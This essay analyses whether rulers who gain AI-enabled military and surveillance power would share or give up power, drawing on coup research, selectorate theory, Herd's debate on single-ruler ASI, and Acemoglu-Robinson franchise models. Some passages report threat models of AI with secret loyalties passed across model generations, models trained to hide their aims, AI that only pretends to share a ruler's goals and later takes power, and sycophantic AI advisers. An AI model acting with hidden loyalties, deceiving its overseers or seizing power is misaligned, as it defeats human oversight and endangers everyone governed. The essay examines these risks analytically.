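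An AI system could also appear to serve the army while secretly being loyal to someone else. Forethought considers an executive at a leading AI company the most likely person to arrange this, because AI systems may by then be doing most of the company's research. The executive could have them pass the secret loyalty on to each new generation of models, until the army bought one that had it. Researchers have already trained models that hide their aims, though in 2025 this deception was still basic and easy to detect.

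Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable systems. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. If AI progress became very fast, a lead of a few months could give a handful of people much better strategic advice and hacking ability than everyone else, including those meant to supervise them. They might not need to control a whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop the rest of the army from intervening.

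Davidson and his co-authors illustrate these routes with invented scenarios, which help to explain how such a coup might work but not how likely it is. They also argue that even if many people helped with the coup, the new ruler could afterwards replace them with AI, including the close allies whom most dictators have spent their careers worrying about. This second part of their argument matters more than the first for whether rulers would yield.

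### Why heads of government have the shortest path

Company executives, military officers and heads of government could all try to seize power, but a head of government would start closest to the goal. An executive would have to build an armed force in secret or take over the state's, and an officer would have to bring other officers with him. A president or party leader already commands the army and the police, and officials obey him by default. He could succeed without the support of most of them if they hesitated to resist, which is easy to arrange if each step he takes is arguably legal.

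An emergency would help a president keep power. A government would have good reasons to take charge of a technology that foreign enemies could use against it, and most officials would probably agree. Courts and elections would be slow to respond. A civil servant who planned to resign as soon as the president broke the law might never be sure whether he had broken it.

The most common objection is that coups hardly ever happen in established democracies. Very few of the more than 200 successful coups worldwide between 1950 and 2010 took place in these countries. Forethought attributes this to their soldiers, who are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. That explanation gives little reason to expect the same protection from an army of machines. Elected leaders have also dismantled democracies without a military coup, as in Russia and Turkey.

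But an elected leader would first have to stay in office until AI could replace an army, which it can't do yet. He would have to keep winning elections or get round them, and he would face several rivals within his own party. The head of China's Communist Party faces far weaker limits of this kind and could wait for the technology.

### Why leaving office looks dangerous

A ruler who has all this could still retire. Goemans (2008), in *Which Way Out?*, studied what happened to leaders after they lost office. About 8% of those who left under their country's normal rules suffered exile, jail or death, compared with 80% of those whom others removed irregularly, mostly in coups. Someone who seizes power has a reason to get rid of his predecessor, who might otherwise gather supporters and come back.

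The risks rulers face after losing power vary by region. Democratic Audit's *It's distasteful* (2016) reports that 23% of the rulers deposed in sub-Saharan Africa since the end of the Cold War went into exile, around 8% went to jail, and 5% died. In non-Western countries as a whole, 6.5% of the rulers who left power after 1989 went to jail and 2% were killed.

Most of these figures describe the danger of losing power rather than the danger of giving it up. A dictator who resigned on a date of his own choosing would count as one of Goemans's regular departures, and 92% of leaders in that group escaped all three punishments. But the group includes many ordinary politicians who had done nothing to make anyone want revenge, so a dictator who has run torture chambers for twenty years cannot expect the same odds by resigning.

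Dictators who lost power have been less likely to be killed when a democracy replaced them than when another autocrat did. Chicago Policy Review's *What Makes Military Dictators Transition Out of Dictatorships?* reports figures from the political scientist Alexandre Debs for 1946 to 2004. New autocratic rulers killed 28 of the 203 military dictators and 21 of the 275 other dictators they replaced, while new democracies killed none of 96. At the rate under autocratic successors, about ten of the 96 would have been killed, so the difference is unlikely to be luck, although dictators who expected mercy may have been more willing to allow democracy. Preliminary evidence from Geddes and colleagues supports the same pattern. They also found that fewer than a quarter of leadership changes in autocracies led to democracy, so a dictator who gives up power cannot be confident that a democracy will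 follow.

Leaders seem to act on these fears. Goemans argues that German and Russian leaders feared what would happen to them after the First World War, so they kept fighting even after they knew they were losing. Idi Amin, the dictator of Uganda, faced a mutiny in 1978 after he began purging his own commanders. He crushed it, then sent troops into Tanzania to pursue the survivors. Tanzania's army fought back and drove him from power the following year.

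AI would change this in two ways. If Amin's regiments had been replaced by obedient machines, he would have had no mutineers to chase across a border, and a ruler with less to fear from his own side could avoid that kind of desperate mistake. But retirement could become more frightening. The successor would inherit systems that could find a former ruler anywhere and would arrest him if ordered to. The successor might be afraid too, because if hidden loyalties are hard to detect, he could never be sure that the machines had stopped obeying his predecessor. In Debs's account, a dictator's military skill makes him a threat to the next autocrat, who therefore has a reason to kill him. A retired ruler who might have a back door into the army would be in much the same position.

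Some rulers have protected themselves before leaving power by imposing a constitution. Albertus and Menaldo (2014), in *Dealing with Dictators*, found that those whose constitution outlasted them were less likely to face severe punishment. But a constitution protects a former ruler only as long as somebody enforces it, and a successor with obedient machines might not have to enforce it.

### Outlasting the ruler's death

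Every dictator so far has been mortal. *Why Dictatorships Fall* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2018) reports that a regime is especially likely to face a crisis when a dictator who has concentrated great power in his own hands dies. He has usually kept anyone else from becoming strong enough to succeed him, because a capable heir might seize power while he is still alive.

A change of leader has freed people less often than one might hope. In the 2014 data, only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies ended the regime, and more than half of those endings produced another autocracy. After extremists assassinated Anwar Sadat, the president of Egypt, in 1981, Hosni Mubarak came from the same inner circle and kept the regime going for thirty years. But small chances add up. If each change of leader brought democracy one time in five, five changes would give about a two-in-three chance of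 at least one democratic opening. (This treats the changes as independent of each other, which is a simplification.)

AI might remove even those chances. In *AGI and Lock-in*, a 2022 report on Forethought's website, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could make a political order last for millions of years. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do essentially any mental work a person can.) A dead ruler's wishes are normally hard to carry out. His constitution is written in general terms, his successors interpret it to suit themselves, and nobody can ask him about a problem he never faced. An AI system that had learned his aims in detail could answer such questions on his behalf.

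Digital records can also survive much longer than people. Computers can store many copies in different places, compare them and correct any that have changed. If a system that ran the police started to behave differently, the other systems could replace it with a copy of the original. The ruler would then need no heir, and his subjects could no longer hope that a successor might be better, or at least weaker.

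Finnveden and his co-authors argue that this is technically feasible, which is a much weaker claim than saying it will happen. Their argument depends on AI that reliably pursues the aims people give it and a political order too strong for any outsider to defeat. It is also stronger if the ruler cares what happens after his death. Some rulers would probably be content to die in office and leave the problems to others. Such a ruler would never give up power himself, but his death would still give his subjects a chance of change.

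### Engineers, generals and rival states

The people who run the AI systems could become a new coalition. In the example, 20 supporters remained after AI had replaced 80. If any of them could switch the systems off, they could demand the €600 million the ruler had hoped to keep, which would raise their pay from €10 million to €40 million each. They might also be hard to replace. If only 50 people in the country understood the systems and a challenger needed 20 of them, each would have a 40% chance of a place in the challenger's coalition, instead of one in a thousand. Selectorate theory implies that loyalty is weak when a small coalition is drawn from a small pool, so a ruler who depended on a few engineers could be less secure than one who depended on a hundred generals.

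The usual reply is that AI could eventually maintain itself, and then the ruler would not need the 20 either. He would then have to worry about the AI's loyalty instead. He could probably tell when a general he had known for thirty years was lying to him, but he cannot look inside an AI system and check whom it obeys, so he would have to trust an engineer or another AI system to tell him. The danger of hidden loyalties therefore applies to dictators as well, particularly those who buy their AI from a foreign company. Hadshar said in an interview with Qureshi in December 2025 that a well-meaning company might secretly build its systems so that it could disable them if a government tried to use them to seize power.

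The generals could also refuse to let the ruler automate the military. They control the armed forces until the robots arrive, and they stand to lose more than anyone else in the country. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect coalition members to prefer arrangements in which the ruler cannot easily replace them. This seems to be the most serious obstacle in an existing autocracy, because the ruler needs his supporters' help to install the systems but cannot credibly promise to keep them afterwards. He might overcome it by replacing them a few at a time, starting with the least popular, or by pointing to a foreign army that had already automated. Generals have often failed to act together against a ruler who was purging them one by one.

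Most other people would lose out as well, including politicians and executives at the companies that fell behind. In the same interview, Hadshar accepted that this is a strong objection, since such a large group ought to be able to stop a handful of people. She answered that the powerful already act strategically, and that danger has not suddenly made people sensible in the past. She also thought that AI tools might help a majority organise much faster.

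Rival states brought down some of the worst regimes of the last century. Other powers conquered Nazi Germany, and the Soviet Union lost a long competition with countries that had different systems. A ruler with AI would still have to worry about neighbours who also had it, but Hadshar sees two ways this outside pressure could fail. One state could become so dominant that it had no rivals left. Or several powers could use AI to enforce a permanent deal to leave one another alone, although it isn't clear that AI could do this. Even an ordinary stalemate would be bad for the people living under these rulers. Nuclear-armed states have rarely dared to invade one another, so their citizens have had to deal with their own governments themselves.

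The AI might not obey the ruler. Forethought notes that someone could stage a coup with systems that only pretended to share his aims, and that these might later take power for themselves. His citizens would gain nothing from his loss of power. But his doubts beforehand could benefit them, because a dictator who suspected that his AI systems might turn on him would have good reason to keep human officers alongside them for years, and he would have to keep those officers happy throughout.

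## The view that secure and wealthy rulers might share power

A dictator who distrusts his AI has to keep some human officers happy. Some writers consider the opposite case, a ruler whose AI systems obey him completely and who has no rivals left. They think he might treat his subjects better than past rulers did, because most of what made those rulers cruel would no longer affect him.

The main current statement of this view comes from Seth Herd, who writes about how to make advanced AI safe. Herd (2026), in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, argues that secure power "probably purifies" the person who holds it. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.) If one powerful person controlled such AI for as long as he liked, Herd gives a 90–99% chance of good to very good results for everyone else. The essay grew out of a month-long written debate with a pseudonymous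 critic, published as Herd and cousin_it (2026), *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?*

Herd readily admits that the percentages are guesses. He would prefer that nobody build such AI until people understand it better, and he accepts a single ruler only because he thinks giving everyone AI that can invent new weapons would be even more dangerous. His essay is mainly about how a ruler would treat people, and much less about whether the ruler would ever let them remove him.

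Four arguments support the hopeful view. A safe ruler has less to fear, a rich ruler gives up little by being generous, rulers want admiration, and AI could improve their judgement.

### Rulers with nothing to fear

Herd thinks the corruption people blame on power comes mostly from the fight for it. For much of history, a king who lost his throne could expect his rivals to kill him and perhaps his children, so he had good reason to strike first. Herd expects that if loyal AI removed that danger, a ruler of average decency would behave better at once and become a better person over the following decades.

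Herd's main historical example is Russian serfdom. He argues that landowners exploited their serfs mostly for money and that some of the worst abuses happened when a noble faced ruin. Herd says he learned everything he knows about the period by asking AI models, so this is fairly weak evidence. One reader replied that the example proved the opposite, because someone who will hurt other people for a small profit is already a bad person, and nearly everyone is tempted by something. Herd answered that a ruler who could produce whatever he wanted would have no use for the profit.

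In the debate, cousin_it argues that rulers treat people worse as the gap in power grows. Leopold II was good to Belgians and murderous in the Congo, and the early United States, which did not need Native Americans' labour, drove them out. Herd blames greed in both cases, for rubber and for land. Both groups of victims had something that others wanted and no way to hold those others to account, so neither example can show whether greed or the gap in power caused the harm.

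A ruler without fear might also neglect people's needs. Repeated famines in India under British rule killed many millions of people, and cousin_it points out that the famines stopped after independence. Few British officials wanted Indians to starve, but hungry villagers could not vote those officials out.

### What generosity costs

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, imagine an economy so large that 5% of it would give everyone on Earth $40,000 a year and excellent healthcare. This would require the world economy to grow 50- to 75-fold, or double about six times. Income per person doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, and at that pace six doublings would take two centuries. They cite the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks the economy could double every year or even every month after human-level machine intelligence.

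A state made extremely rich by AI might end poverty everywhere with 0.1% of its income. Whether it gave 0.1% or 10% would matter much less than whether it gave anything, so even a ruler who cared very little about others could do them enormous good. However, Bostrom and his co-authors are describing what policy should aim for, not predicting that rulers will be generous.

Giving away most of one's wealth, say 99% of it, is a much bigger sacrifice. Whether it gets easier as a ruler grows richer depends on whether he eventually has everything he wants. Economists represent wants with a utility function, a formula that converts a person's resources, c, into a measure of their satisfaction.

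With logarithmic utility, u = ln c, each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of satisfaction. A ruler whose wealth falls from c to c/100 loses ln c − ln(c/100) = ln 100, or about 4.6, in utility. This loss doesn't depend on c, so the sacrifice hurts just as much however rich he is.

With u = 1 − 1/c, satisfaction approaches 1 but never reaches it, so extra wealth eventually adds almost nothing. The ruler's loss is 100/c − 1/c, or 99/c, which shrinks as he gets richer.

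| Resources before the gift | Resources left | Loss if u = ln c | Loss if u = 1 − 1/c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 4.6 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 1 | 4.6 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 4.6 | 0.099 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 4.6 | 0.0001 |

Suppose seeing everyone else live well is worth 0.2 in utility to the ruler. If his wants can be satisfied, he gives up nearly everything once he has more than 495 units. With logarithmic utility, he never does. The abundance argument for giving up nearly everything therefore works only for a ruler whose wants can be satisfied, as most people's wants for food and comfort can. A ruler who wants to settle as many galaxies as possible would probably never feel he had enough.

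A gift of fixed size becomes easier to give as a ruler gets richer. If his utility is the logarithm of his wealth, giving away 5 units lowers his utility by 0.69 when he has 10 units, but by only 0.005 when he has 1,000. He can always want more and still lift everyone out of poverty, as long as what the poor need grows more slowly than his fortune.

A group of rulers might be more generous than one. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* explains how people who care only slightly about a shared goal could put all their spending into it. If 1,000 owners of AI each valued a euro spent on curing disease at one five-hundredth of a euro spent on themselves, none would give alone. But if they all agreed to match one another, each euro an owner gave would bring in €1,000 for curing disease, which would be worth €2 to that owner. A sole ruler has nobody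 to make this agreement with. The argument assumes that satisfaction rises in proportion to spending, and the shared goal could be a bad one.

### Goods and authority

A ruler could provide every citizen with housing, medical care, €100,000 a year and permission to criticize him in the press indefinitely, without ever giving them the power to overrule him.

Herd doubts that people would miss having a say. In the comments on the debate, he writes that citizens of democracies don't have much say and don't feel that they do. One vote rarely changes anything, but voters as a group can remove officials, as they did when Georgia utility commissioners lost their seats over electricity bills.

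Wealth could still give rulers less reason to cling to office. Suppose a ruler in a poor country has 10 units of wealth in office and would have half a unit in retirement. Under the formula in which wants run out, leaving lowers his well-being by 1.9. If growth multiplies both amounts by 100, the loss falls to 0.019. His rivals would also gain less by replacing him, since they would already live well. This is probably the best reason to expect abundance to make rulers more willing to share power as well as money, and some regimes have conceded while they were strong.

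But once money stops mattering, the ruler's decision depends on everything else he could gain or lose. If he thinks there is a 1% chance that his successor will imprison him, and prison would be a loss of 5, his expected loss is 0.05, more than twice the loss from having less wealth. Authority is also harder than wealth to give away in small pieces. He can let town councils run the parks, but he keeps the final say as long as he can overrule them.

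The argument from security could also give a ruler a reason to keep power. Herd expects a ruler to be kind because nobody can threaten him. If the ruler accepted rules that let other people remove him, they could threaten him again, so a ruler who believed Herd might conclude that staying in power was better for his subjects.

### Admiration

Herd thinks most people would rather be remembered as a hero than as a villain if both were equally easy. A ruler could most easily win admiration by giving people what they want, and a competent AI adviser would tell the ruler so. A ruler who wants to be admired could even give up office, since the world admires a few rulers mainly because they resigned.

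A reader of the debate replied that many people today are physically safe and still worry constantly about what others think of them. A ruler like that might try to control what people read and believe. Herd agreed that this is a real concern but thinks it is much milder than the fear of torture. He also suggested that a ruler could use AI to make everyone think highly of him, and that this "doesn't need to be very harmful in itself". That idea would horrify many people. Herd's essay treats mind control as a risk, but he expects forced admiration to lose much of its appeal.

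Saparmurat Niyazov, who ruled Turkmenistan until his death in 2006, did not seem to tire of praise. He renamed January after himself and April after his mother, and built a gold statue of himself that turned to face the sun. Turkmenistan had some of the world's largest natural gas reserves, but most of its people stayed poor. Niyazov's power was less secure than the kind Herd has in mind, but his example suggests that a ruler can enjoy praise without earning it.

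### Advice from machines

Herd blames many of the deaths under dictatorships on ignorance. Mao Zedong had the Chinese kill sparrows to protect the harvest, and the insects that the sparrows had eaten then damaged the crops. In the Soviet Union, a regional party chief promised Nikita Khrushchev to triple meat production, and slaughtered so many animals that he crippled it. Officials had strong reasons to tell these leaders what they wanted to hear. A loyal superintelligence would tell a ruler what such policies would do.

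AI could help a ruler think about right and wrong. Herd expects that after long discussion with an honest adviser, most people would want to leave others free and help them live well, while keeping a large share of resources for their own projects.

Herd's critic, cousin_it, who cites the US government's demand that Anthropic's AI place no restrictions on the government, thinks no ruler would accept such an adviser because rulers have always wanted yes-men. Herd agrees that today's AI flatters its users and expects this to continue for a while. But he argues that an AI able to invent new technology must be good at telling truth from wishful thinking, so it would flatter a ruler only if asked to, and the ruler would remember asking. Herd may overestimate how much rulers mind being flattered. He says in a footnote that people avoid those who raise painful questions, and that a ruler might therefore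 order his AI to be sycophantic.

At least once, Mao received accurate advice and punished the man who gave it. In 1959 his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to him about the failures of the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to rapidly industrialise China. Mao dismissed him and continued the campaign, and tens of millions of people died in the famine.

Another reader of the debate supposes that Herd's ruler has a small, constant chance each day of asking his AI to help him become a better person. If the chance is one in 10,000, he is 84% likely to have asked within fifty years. But he might first ask for something that ends his interest in becoming better, such as endless entertainment or an ideology that makes him certain he is right. If the two requests are equally likely on any given day, the chance that the good one comes first is only half, and waiting longer does not improve it. If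 he is three times as likely to make the bad request, the chance falls to a quarter.

Herd replied that the ruler would not have to change. If he felt even slightly more goodwill than ill will towards people, he could tell his AI to improve their lives and leave the details to it. The outcome would then depend heavily on what sort of person he was when he took power.

### Who reaches the top

Ruthless people are rare, but a long competition could make them common among the winners. Suppose 2% of politicians are ruthless, and a ruthless politician is five times as likely as anyone else to win each promotion. After one promotion, about 9% of those remaining are ruthless, and after three, about 72% are.

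Nobody knows the real numbers, but Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, suspects that the people who would seize power are likelier than average to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy). He also points out, as Herd does, that many such people do harm to get something they want, so a ruler who already had everything might behave better. But having everything would not stop someone who enjoyed cruelty or wanted revenge. *What is malevolence?* likewise predicts that people in power will be substantially likelier than the general population to behave malevolently.

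*Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) pooled earlier workplace studies and found only a very weak link between psychopathic traits and becoming a leader. But company managers are a poor guide to people who plan coups, because managers face bosses, courts and rivals who can report them.

Herd replies that people often gain power because others find them trustworthy and cooperative. This is a fair point about elected leaders, who need millions of supporters, but it is less reassuring about someone who uses AI to take power, because he would need fewer people to trust him. However, he might need technical skill more than a talent for intimidation, so past dictators, like elected leaders, may be a poor guide to his character.

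Herd's own list of risks starts with cruel people. He thinks fewer than 1% of people are plainly sadistic towards most others, but that they are overrepresented in powerful positions and that no amount of safety or information would improve them. He estimates a 1–10% chance that the people most likely to control advanced AI would bring about a truly horrible outcome.

Herd also worries about rulers who are less obviously bad. A decent ruler could make a huge moral mistake and never correct it, for instance by refusing to accept that some AI systems might have feelings. Another might want something most people would hate, such as an empty universe to be alone in. A ruler could also erase cultures and their history, or stop moral progress, although Herd expects that boredom or curiosity would eventually restart it. He thinks a small group that cooperated well would be safer than one person,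 because a single cruel member could not decide everything.

### Experiments on power

Herd says psychology supports his view only indirectly. No experiment has given anyone decades of secure power, and some of the best-known studies of power have turned out to be unreliable.

In 1971 Philip Zimbardo paid students to act as guards and prisoners in a mock prison at Stanford University. Some guards soon began to humiliate the prisoners, and he ended the experiment after six days. Many people took this as proof that power makes ordinary people cruel. *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (Le Texier, 2019) reports archival evidence that the researchers had coached the guards. *Rethinking the Psychology of Tyranny* (Reicher and Haslam, 2006) describes a mock prison without such coaching, where the guards were uneasy about using their authority and the prisoners overthrew them.

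In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006), Galinsky and colleagues asked some people to remember a time when they had power over someone, and others to remember a time when someone had power over them. Each person then drew a letter E on their forehead. Those who had remembered having power were almost three times as likely to draw it so that it looked backwards to everyone else, which suggested that power makes people worse at seeing other points of view. *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole and colleagues, 2016) repeated the experiment on a much larger scale, at around twenty universities, and found no such effect.

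Bendahan and colleagues (2015) provide better evidence from an experiment with real money. In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone*, some participants decided how much they and their followers would earn. These leaders could take more for themselves by reducing the group's total, and they did so more often when they had more followers and more freedom to choose. Honest people did it less at first, but power affected them too. The leaders had nothing to fear from their followers, which is some evidence against the idea that security is enough to make rulers share power. But they still wanted the money, so the experiment provides little evidence about a ruler who has everything he wants.

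Research on wealth is a little more encouraging. One well-known set of small studies reported that richer people were more likely to cheat. *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class on Prosocial Behavior* (Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle, 2015) used much bigger surveys and mostly found that better-off people were more likely to give to charity and to volunteer. But people who are generous with money may still be unwilling to accept being overruled, which these surveys did not test.

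### Rivals in a rich world

The view that secure and wealthy rulers might share power is harder to believe when there are several rulers. cousin_it argues that competition can use up any amount of wealth, and that the winners will be those who spend the least on ordinary people. Herd answers that states cannot keep building weapons forever without using them, and that even 1% of a fast-growing economy would make people richer than they have ever been.

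A simple calculation somewhat supports Herd. Suppose two rulers have equal economies that double every year when they reinvest everything. If one of them spends 1% of each year's output on his people and reinvests the rest, his economy will be only about 5% smaller than his rival's after ten years. That gap could decide a very close war, but it is too small to explain why both rulers would have to leave their people with nothing.

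Fear between factions could be harder to overcome. In a rich country, a religious party and a secular party might each have all the money they could want, but each might still believe that the other would close its schools and arrest its leaders if it controlled the AI systems that run the police. Neither could trust a promise not to do this, because the winner could break it safely, so each would have a reason to take control first. Paying them both more would not help, since neither is after the other's money. The danger of rivalry is one of Herd's main reasons for preferring a single ruler, but one of the parties would then have to accept being ruled by the other.

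## Whether rulers concede only when threatened

Many scholars of past reforms think that rulers made concessions only when they feared their people. If they are right, a ruler whom AI protects from revolt would keep his power, however rich and well advised he was. Other scholars explain the same reforms by rulers' confidence, quarrels among the powerful, or blunders, and some of these causes might still lead rulers to share power even if revolt became impossible. Hardly any of this research mentions AI, so predictions about such a ruler are inferences from each theory unless its author made them.

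### Why frightened rulers offered the vote

Most Western countries widened the vote in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, which allowed poor voters to tax the rich every year. Paying angry crowds to go home ought to have been cheaper for the elite. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain the choice as a commitment problem in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000). A crowd cannot stay in the streets forever, and everyone in it knows that the elite can stop paying once they go home. The vote is more convincing because it lets the poor set taxes themselves after the danger to the elite has passed.

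An example with invented numbers shows when money is enough to prevent a revolt. Suppose a poor person gets 30 in an ordinary year, and the rulers raise this to 80 in a year when the poor could revolt. After a revolt, the person would get 60 a year, since the fighting destroys part of the economy. With the vote, they would get 65 a year. People care less about the future than about the present, so each year counts for 0.9 times as much as the year before (economists call 0.9 the discount factor). This makes a payment every year for ever worth ten times the yearly amount. Revolt is therefore worth 600, the vote 650, and carrying on with no concessions 300.

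The value of the rulers' promise depends on q, the chance that any given year is one in which the poor could revolt. Let T be what the promise is worth to them in a year of threat, and N what it is worth in an ordinary year:

T = 80 + 0.9 × [qT + (1 − q)N]

N = 30 + 0.9 × [qT + (1 − q)N]

The two differ only in this year's payment, so N = T − 50. Putting that into the first line gives T = 350 + 450q.

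If q is 0.1, the promise is worth 395. The poor would rather revolt and get 600, so the rulers, who would lose everything in a revolt, have to offer the vote. If q is 0.7, the promise is worth 665, so the poor accept it and the rulers stay in charge. The rulers would need to pay only about 71 in years of threat, which would cost them an average of 59 a year, compared with 65 if the poor could vote. The poor accept the promise if q is above about 0.56.

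People who can threaten their rulers often may be less likely to get the vote, because the prospect of another threat keeps the rulers paying them. Acemoglu and Robinson think this is why Germany, which had by far the largest left-wing party in Europe, got a welfare state long before it got a government that answered to voters. Britain and France had weaker labour movements and widened the vote earlier. The explanation is clever, but it rests on very few countries.

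The exact cut-off shouldn't be taken too seriously. In the original model, rulers cannot pay more in a year of threat than voters would later take, because people would move into untaxed work if taxes went any higher. If the rulers can pay only 65 instead of 80, their promise is worth 335 + 315q, and money is enough only if q is above 0.84. The poor might also accept money now if they expected the vote next time. At a q of 0.1 this would be worth only 516, so they would revolt. But for q between about 0.28 and 0.56, the rulers would be tempted to keep putting the vote off. Acemoglu and Robinson have since corrected the formal statement of their result, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) comments on the correction.

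### A rare revolt and a hopeless one

AI could protect a ruler by making it so hard for people to organise that they could rarely revolt. Or it could leave them free to revolt but make sure it went badly for them. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, these two kinds of protection have very different results.

Suppose surveillance software finds most plots early and cuts q from 0.7 to 0.1, so that the ruler faces a threat about once in ten years. When a threat does come, people know they may not get another chance for a long time, so they won't settle for money and he has to give them the vote. At a q of 0.01, they might wait a century for the opportunity, but they would insist on the vote even more firmly. Unless q were exactly zero, a ruler who made revolt very rare could still lose power in a single bad year, perhaps when the software failed.

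A hopeless revolt is different. The table keeps q at 0.1 and changes what people would have after a revolt.

| What revolt would leave the poor each year | Value of revolt | What the rulers have to concede |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | Nothing |
| 35 | 350 | Money in years of threat |
| 60 | 600 | The vote |
| 70 | 700 | Even the vote is not enough |

People who already have 30 a year would not revolt if they expected a revolt to leave them with only 20 on average, even in a year when they could all march together. That could happen because the rebels could not run the automated economy they had captured. It could also happen because they had only a one-in-three chance of defeating an army of drones, and would get 60 if they won and nothing if they lost. In both cases, the ruler has no reason to offer them anything. This bleak implication of the theory does not depend on the ruler being cruel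 or unusually greedy.

Real rulers could also use force, which Acemoglu and Robinson left out of this first model and added in later work. Rulers repress if they would lose less by it than by allowing democracy. AI would probably make repression easier, since drones need no pay and, unlike soldiers, won't refuse to fire on relatives in the crowd.

The model also assumes that rulers who have granted the vote can never take it back. *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 1999) drops this assumption. Elites may stage a coup because they lose so much under democracy, and very unequal countries may swing back and forth between democracy and dictatorship. In the example, people would rather revolt if they think there is more than about a 2% chance each year that the ruler will cancel the vote for good and put them back on 30, because the vote is then worth less than 600 to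 them.

A ruler who is about to receive a robot army may be unable to make a convincing promise of concessions, even if he is sincere, because his people can see that he will soon be able to break it. They have a reason to revolt before the army arrives, and he has a reason to hold out until then. The last few years before it arrives could be more violent than earlier or later years.

### Riots and the election of 1831

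It is hard to test whether fear makes people accept reform, because frightening events usually frighten a whole country at once. The Swing riots, however, struck only some parts of England, and almost all of them took place between two general elections. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, used the riots to study how the Reform Act of 1832 came about.

In March 1831, when at most 3% of English people could vote, the House of Commons approved a reform bill by 302 votes to 301. Earl Grey, the prime minister, thought this majority too small to persuade the House of Lords, so he asked the king for a new election, which became a referendum on the bill. Grey's party, the Whigs, supported reform along with a few Radicals, and nearly all the Tories opposed it. Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots and counted how many had happened within 10 km of each of the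 244 English constituencies. They tested whether reformers won more seats where more riots had happened nearby, after allowing for how well the Whigs had done in 1826, how the local members had voted on an earlier reform proposal, who controlled the seat, and what work people did there.

Each riot within 10 km raised the reformers' share of a constituency's seats by about 0.47 percentage points. Aidt and Franck say the riots explain about half of the reformers' overall gain, from 42.9% of seats in 1830 to 56.6% in 1831. That looks high, because the average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby, which at 0.47 points each comes to about 4.5 points, or a third of the gain. But another of their methods suggests a larger effect. It found that reformers did about 14 points better in constituencies with more than one riot nearby than in similar ones with one or none.

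Aidt and Franck give two good reasons to think that the riots increased support for reform, rather than happening to break out in places already turning towards it. First, the riots do not predict how those places voted in 1826, in 1830 (before most of the riots) or in 1835. Second, the riots spread along the main roads from Sevenoaks in Kent, where the first three took place, so a town's distance from Sevenoaks on foot partly determined how many it had. Using only the differences in rioting that this distance predicts, they estimate that each riot added about 2.5 points, five times the simple estimate. The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction, both because this estimate is so large and because distance from Sevenoaks adds little to predicting where the riots were once they allow for latitude and longitude.

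Riots 50 to 75 km away had no clear effect. Voters seem to have reacted much more to burning haystacks they could see than to reports of them elsewhere. By the time they voted, most of the rioting was over and the government had sent troops against it, so they were worried about a future revolt rather than giving in to one that was about to succeed. The next revolt might join farm labourers to workers in the growing industrial cities, and voters knew that the French had overthrown their king the previous July.

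The men who rioted did not get the vote. The Act raised the electorate from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%, and the new voters were people with property. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's original theory badly, because they argue that a reform which leaves the poor in a minority does not commit the rich to anything. They later allowed for such cases by supposing that a revolt may need middle-class leaders, in which case giving those leaders the vote can be enough to prevent it. The 1831 election is therefore good evidence that fear makes privileged people accept reform, but much weaker evidence that the vote was a promise to the people they feared.

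The bill could also have failed at several points besides the election. The Lords rejected it that autumn, and it became law only after more riots, this time in the towns, and a promise from the king to create new lords if necessary. Acemoglu and Robinson quote Grey as saying that he wanted reform to avoid revolution, but Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, argues that they misread his statements.

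A ruler with AI might have less reason to fear the next revolt than the voters of 1831 did. They couldn't reliably tell whether the labourers would come back in greater numbers, whereas he might be able to watch every village and count the people who were angry. But if he depended on a few thousand shareholders and officials who trusted the AI less than he did, their fear of a revolt could still lead him to concede.

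### Fear in other countries

Unrest often came before reform elsewhere too. Aidt, Leon and colleagues, in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, report evidence for the theory from Britain, nineteenth-century Europe and Africa. Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by mistake*, reviews several other studies. One study of 348 extensions of the vote found that they were more frequent after unrest. Another looked for evidence that fear of revolution had led to reform in 16 Western countries, and found that it was clear in only two and ambiguous in three more. A third found that about half of the 78 transitions to democracy between 1980 and 2008 took place amid conflict over who got what.

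These findings are less contradictory than they look because Acemoglu and Robinson's theory has several steps. Unrest has to threaten the rulers, the rulers have to respond by giving the vote to the people who threatened them, and those people have to use it to get a larger share of the country's income. British taxes rose from about 8% of national income in 1867 to almost 19% in 1927, although the First World War also raised them. Few other cases fit every step as well as Britain does.

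Acemoglu and Robinson do not think that fear explains every concession. Some British women got the vote in 1918 and the rest in 1928, and although suffragettes had bombed railway stations, they never came close to starting a revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute this reform mostly to changing views of women. They add that giving women the vote does little to redistribute money from rich to poor, so social values could matter more than money. This is perhaps a reason for hope about AI, because a ruler whom nobody could threaten might still grant a right that had become embarrassing to refuse, provided that it didn't endanger his position.

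### Conceding from strength

The political scientists Dan Slater and Joseph Wong studied ruling parties in Asia, most famously Taiwan's, that allowed free elections while they were still strong. Such a party can give up its monopoly and still expect to stay in office, because it has money, experienced candidates and a record of economic growth to campaign on. It also has to believe that the country will stay calm. Slater and Wong argue that the best time to allow free elections is just after the party's peak, when it has seen signs of decline, such as a poor local election or a large protest, but would still win a fair vote.

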